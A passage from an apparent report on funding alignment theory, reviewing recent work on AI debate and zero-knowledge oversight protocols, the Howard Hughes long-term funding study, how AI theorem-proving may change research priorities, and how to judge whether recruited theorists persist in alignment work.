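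One suitable kind is a computation whose result stays the same even if a few judgments are wrong. If more than 1% of the judgments must change to alter the result, one of their protocols needs a number of checks proportional to 1/0.01, or 100, however long the computation is. Prover-estimator debate also excludes arguments that depend on one delicate step, so two groups using different methods have arrived at similar conditions.

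*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), by cryptographers at EPFL and MIT, considers an AI system that judges from medical records whether someone is fit to work at heights. They prove that an employer can't always check such a conclusion without learning something about the records, even with debate. Checking without learning about the records becomes possible if the physician who answers the questions signs each answer cryptographically. With signatures, the checks need neither an honest opponent nor a computation that tolerates errors, so the result is useful for alignment as well as privacy.

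| Work on debate | Authors' employers at the time | Authors from outside the original circle |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposal, 2018 | OpenAI | None |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Google DeepMind | None |
| Prover-estimator debate, June 2025 | Google DeepMind, AISI | None |
| Judge's reading time, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, AISI, Haifa, Rutgers | 2 of 6 |
| Corrected prover-estimator paper, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, Resolution, Berkeley, Austin | 3 of 6 |
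| Single-system proofs, July 2026 | MIT | 3 of 3 |
| Sensitivity protocol, October 2026 | Austin, Berkeley, Google DeepMind | 3 of 4 |
| Private oversight, October 2026 | EPFL, MIT | 3 of 3 |

Debate still has no complete protocol, and UK AISI considers every version in its list insufficient in some way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any investigation into scalable oversight. This is reasonable, because most theorems about debate show that a good strategy exists, but a developer also needs training to find it.

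### Long-term funding in the life sciences

The best-known comparison of long-term funding with project grants comes from American biomedical research. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators in the mid-1990s. The institute funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. The usual National Institutes of Health grant funds a stated project, and researchers with few results have trouble renewing it.

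The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on such project grants. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to those who most resembled the Howard Hughes investigators, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that the appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, which suggests they took more risks.

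The study can't isolate the effect of a longer grant. The appointments weren't random, so the institute's selectors may have recognised promise that didn't show in publication records, and the investigators also gained money and prestige.

The study has a more basic limit when applied to alignment, because it measured the quality of scientists' work and their funder let them pursue whatever interested them. A complexity theorist with the same freedom might use it to do better complexity theory instead of working on alignment. Coefficient Giving reduced that risk by choosing someone who had already spent two years on alignment. A funder of newcomers could start with one-year grants and offer five-year grants to those who find an alignment problem they want to pursue.

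### If AI models can prove the theorems

Funders who award a long grant also assume that the work will still need doing in five years. An OpenAI model has already resolved one of ARC's conjectures, and similar things have happened in other fields. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) refutes a hypothesis that six theorists had proposed in a paper at that year's STOC. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the core idea of the proof.

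If models can do this, the scarce work may be deciding what to prove. Recent papers give some support to this view. Chiesa and colleagues report that they wrote their main impossibility proof themselves, but that AI tools drafted some of their other proofs from ideas they had supplied. The mistake in prover-estimator debate was in a definition, and the apparent slip in Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture is in its statement, so a correct proof of the wrong claim would not have helped in either case.

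But AI models can also help with stating problems. Within months of publishing their hypothesis, six people learned from Jin's counterexample that it was wrong. A theorist with such a model can try out many more definitions, so alignment may need fewer theorists both to state its problems and to solve them. Good problem statements also tend to come from people who have struggled with proofs. Chen, Li and Xun worked through a flawed theorem before they found a better way to describe stability, and students who leave every proof to a model may not learn to state problems well.

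On balance the argument seems right for the next few years, and it favors groups that help alignment researchers turn vague worries into precise questions, because that help is still scarce. A consulting group that only takes in precise questions and returns proofs will increasingly compete with faster, cheaper AI models. Dunbar and Aaronson's paper mostly helps with choosing the questions, since its theorem identifies when a question is worth asking.

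The speed of change is also a reason to fund groups rather than individual projects. A theorist whose grant has milestones for a particular theorem may have to keep working towards it after a model has proved it, whereas a group can move to another problem the same week.

### What the record shows so far

Aaronson passes the 24-month test if his leave at OpenAI counts as the scheme. He was new to alignment when the company hired him in 2022, and the leave ended in 2024. His paper with Dunbar, supported by another funder, came out in October 2025. One case is not enough to estimate a persistence rate, and there appears to be no follow-up of other theorists who spent time at OpenAI.

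The Austin group has no persistence rate either. If its grant ends in mid-2028, its persistence check is due in mid-2030. Both of Li's debate papers acknowledge the grant, so neither counts as sustained research yet. Xun's support comes from elsewhere, so his work may be a sign that the subject is spreading within the university. An evaluator should also look up Dunbar, who was at the stage where a first research project can decide what someone studies next.

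The MIT researchers who wrote the single-system proofs don't belong to any recruiting scheme described here, though Yael Kalai helps organise the ML and cryptography reading group. If Chen and colleagues write more on oversight, it may be because a decade of papers made the problem precise.

Such interest takes time to appear. An evaluator who looked for outside work on debate 24 months after the 2023 paper would have found the paper by Elad Hazan and three co-authors and little else. The MIT paper came out eight months after that check. A funder of university groups should therefore check again at five years, when the first students will also be graduating.
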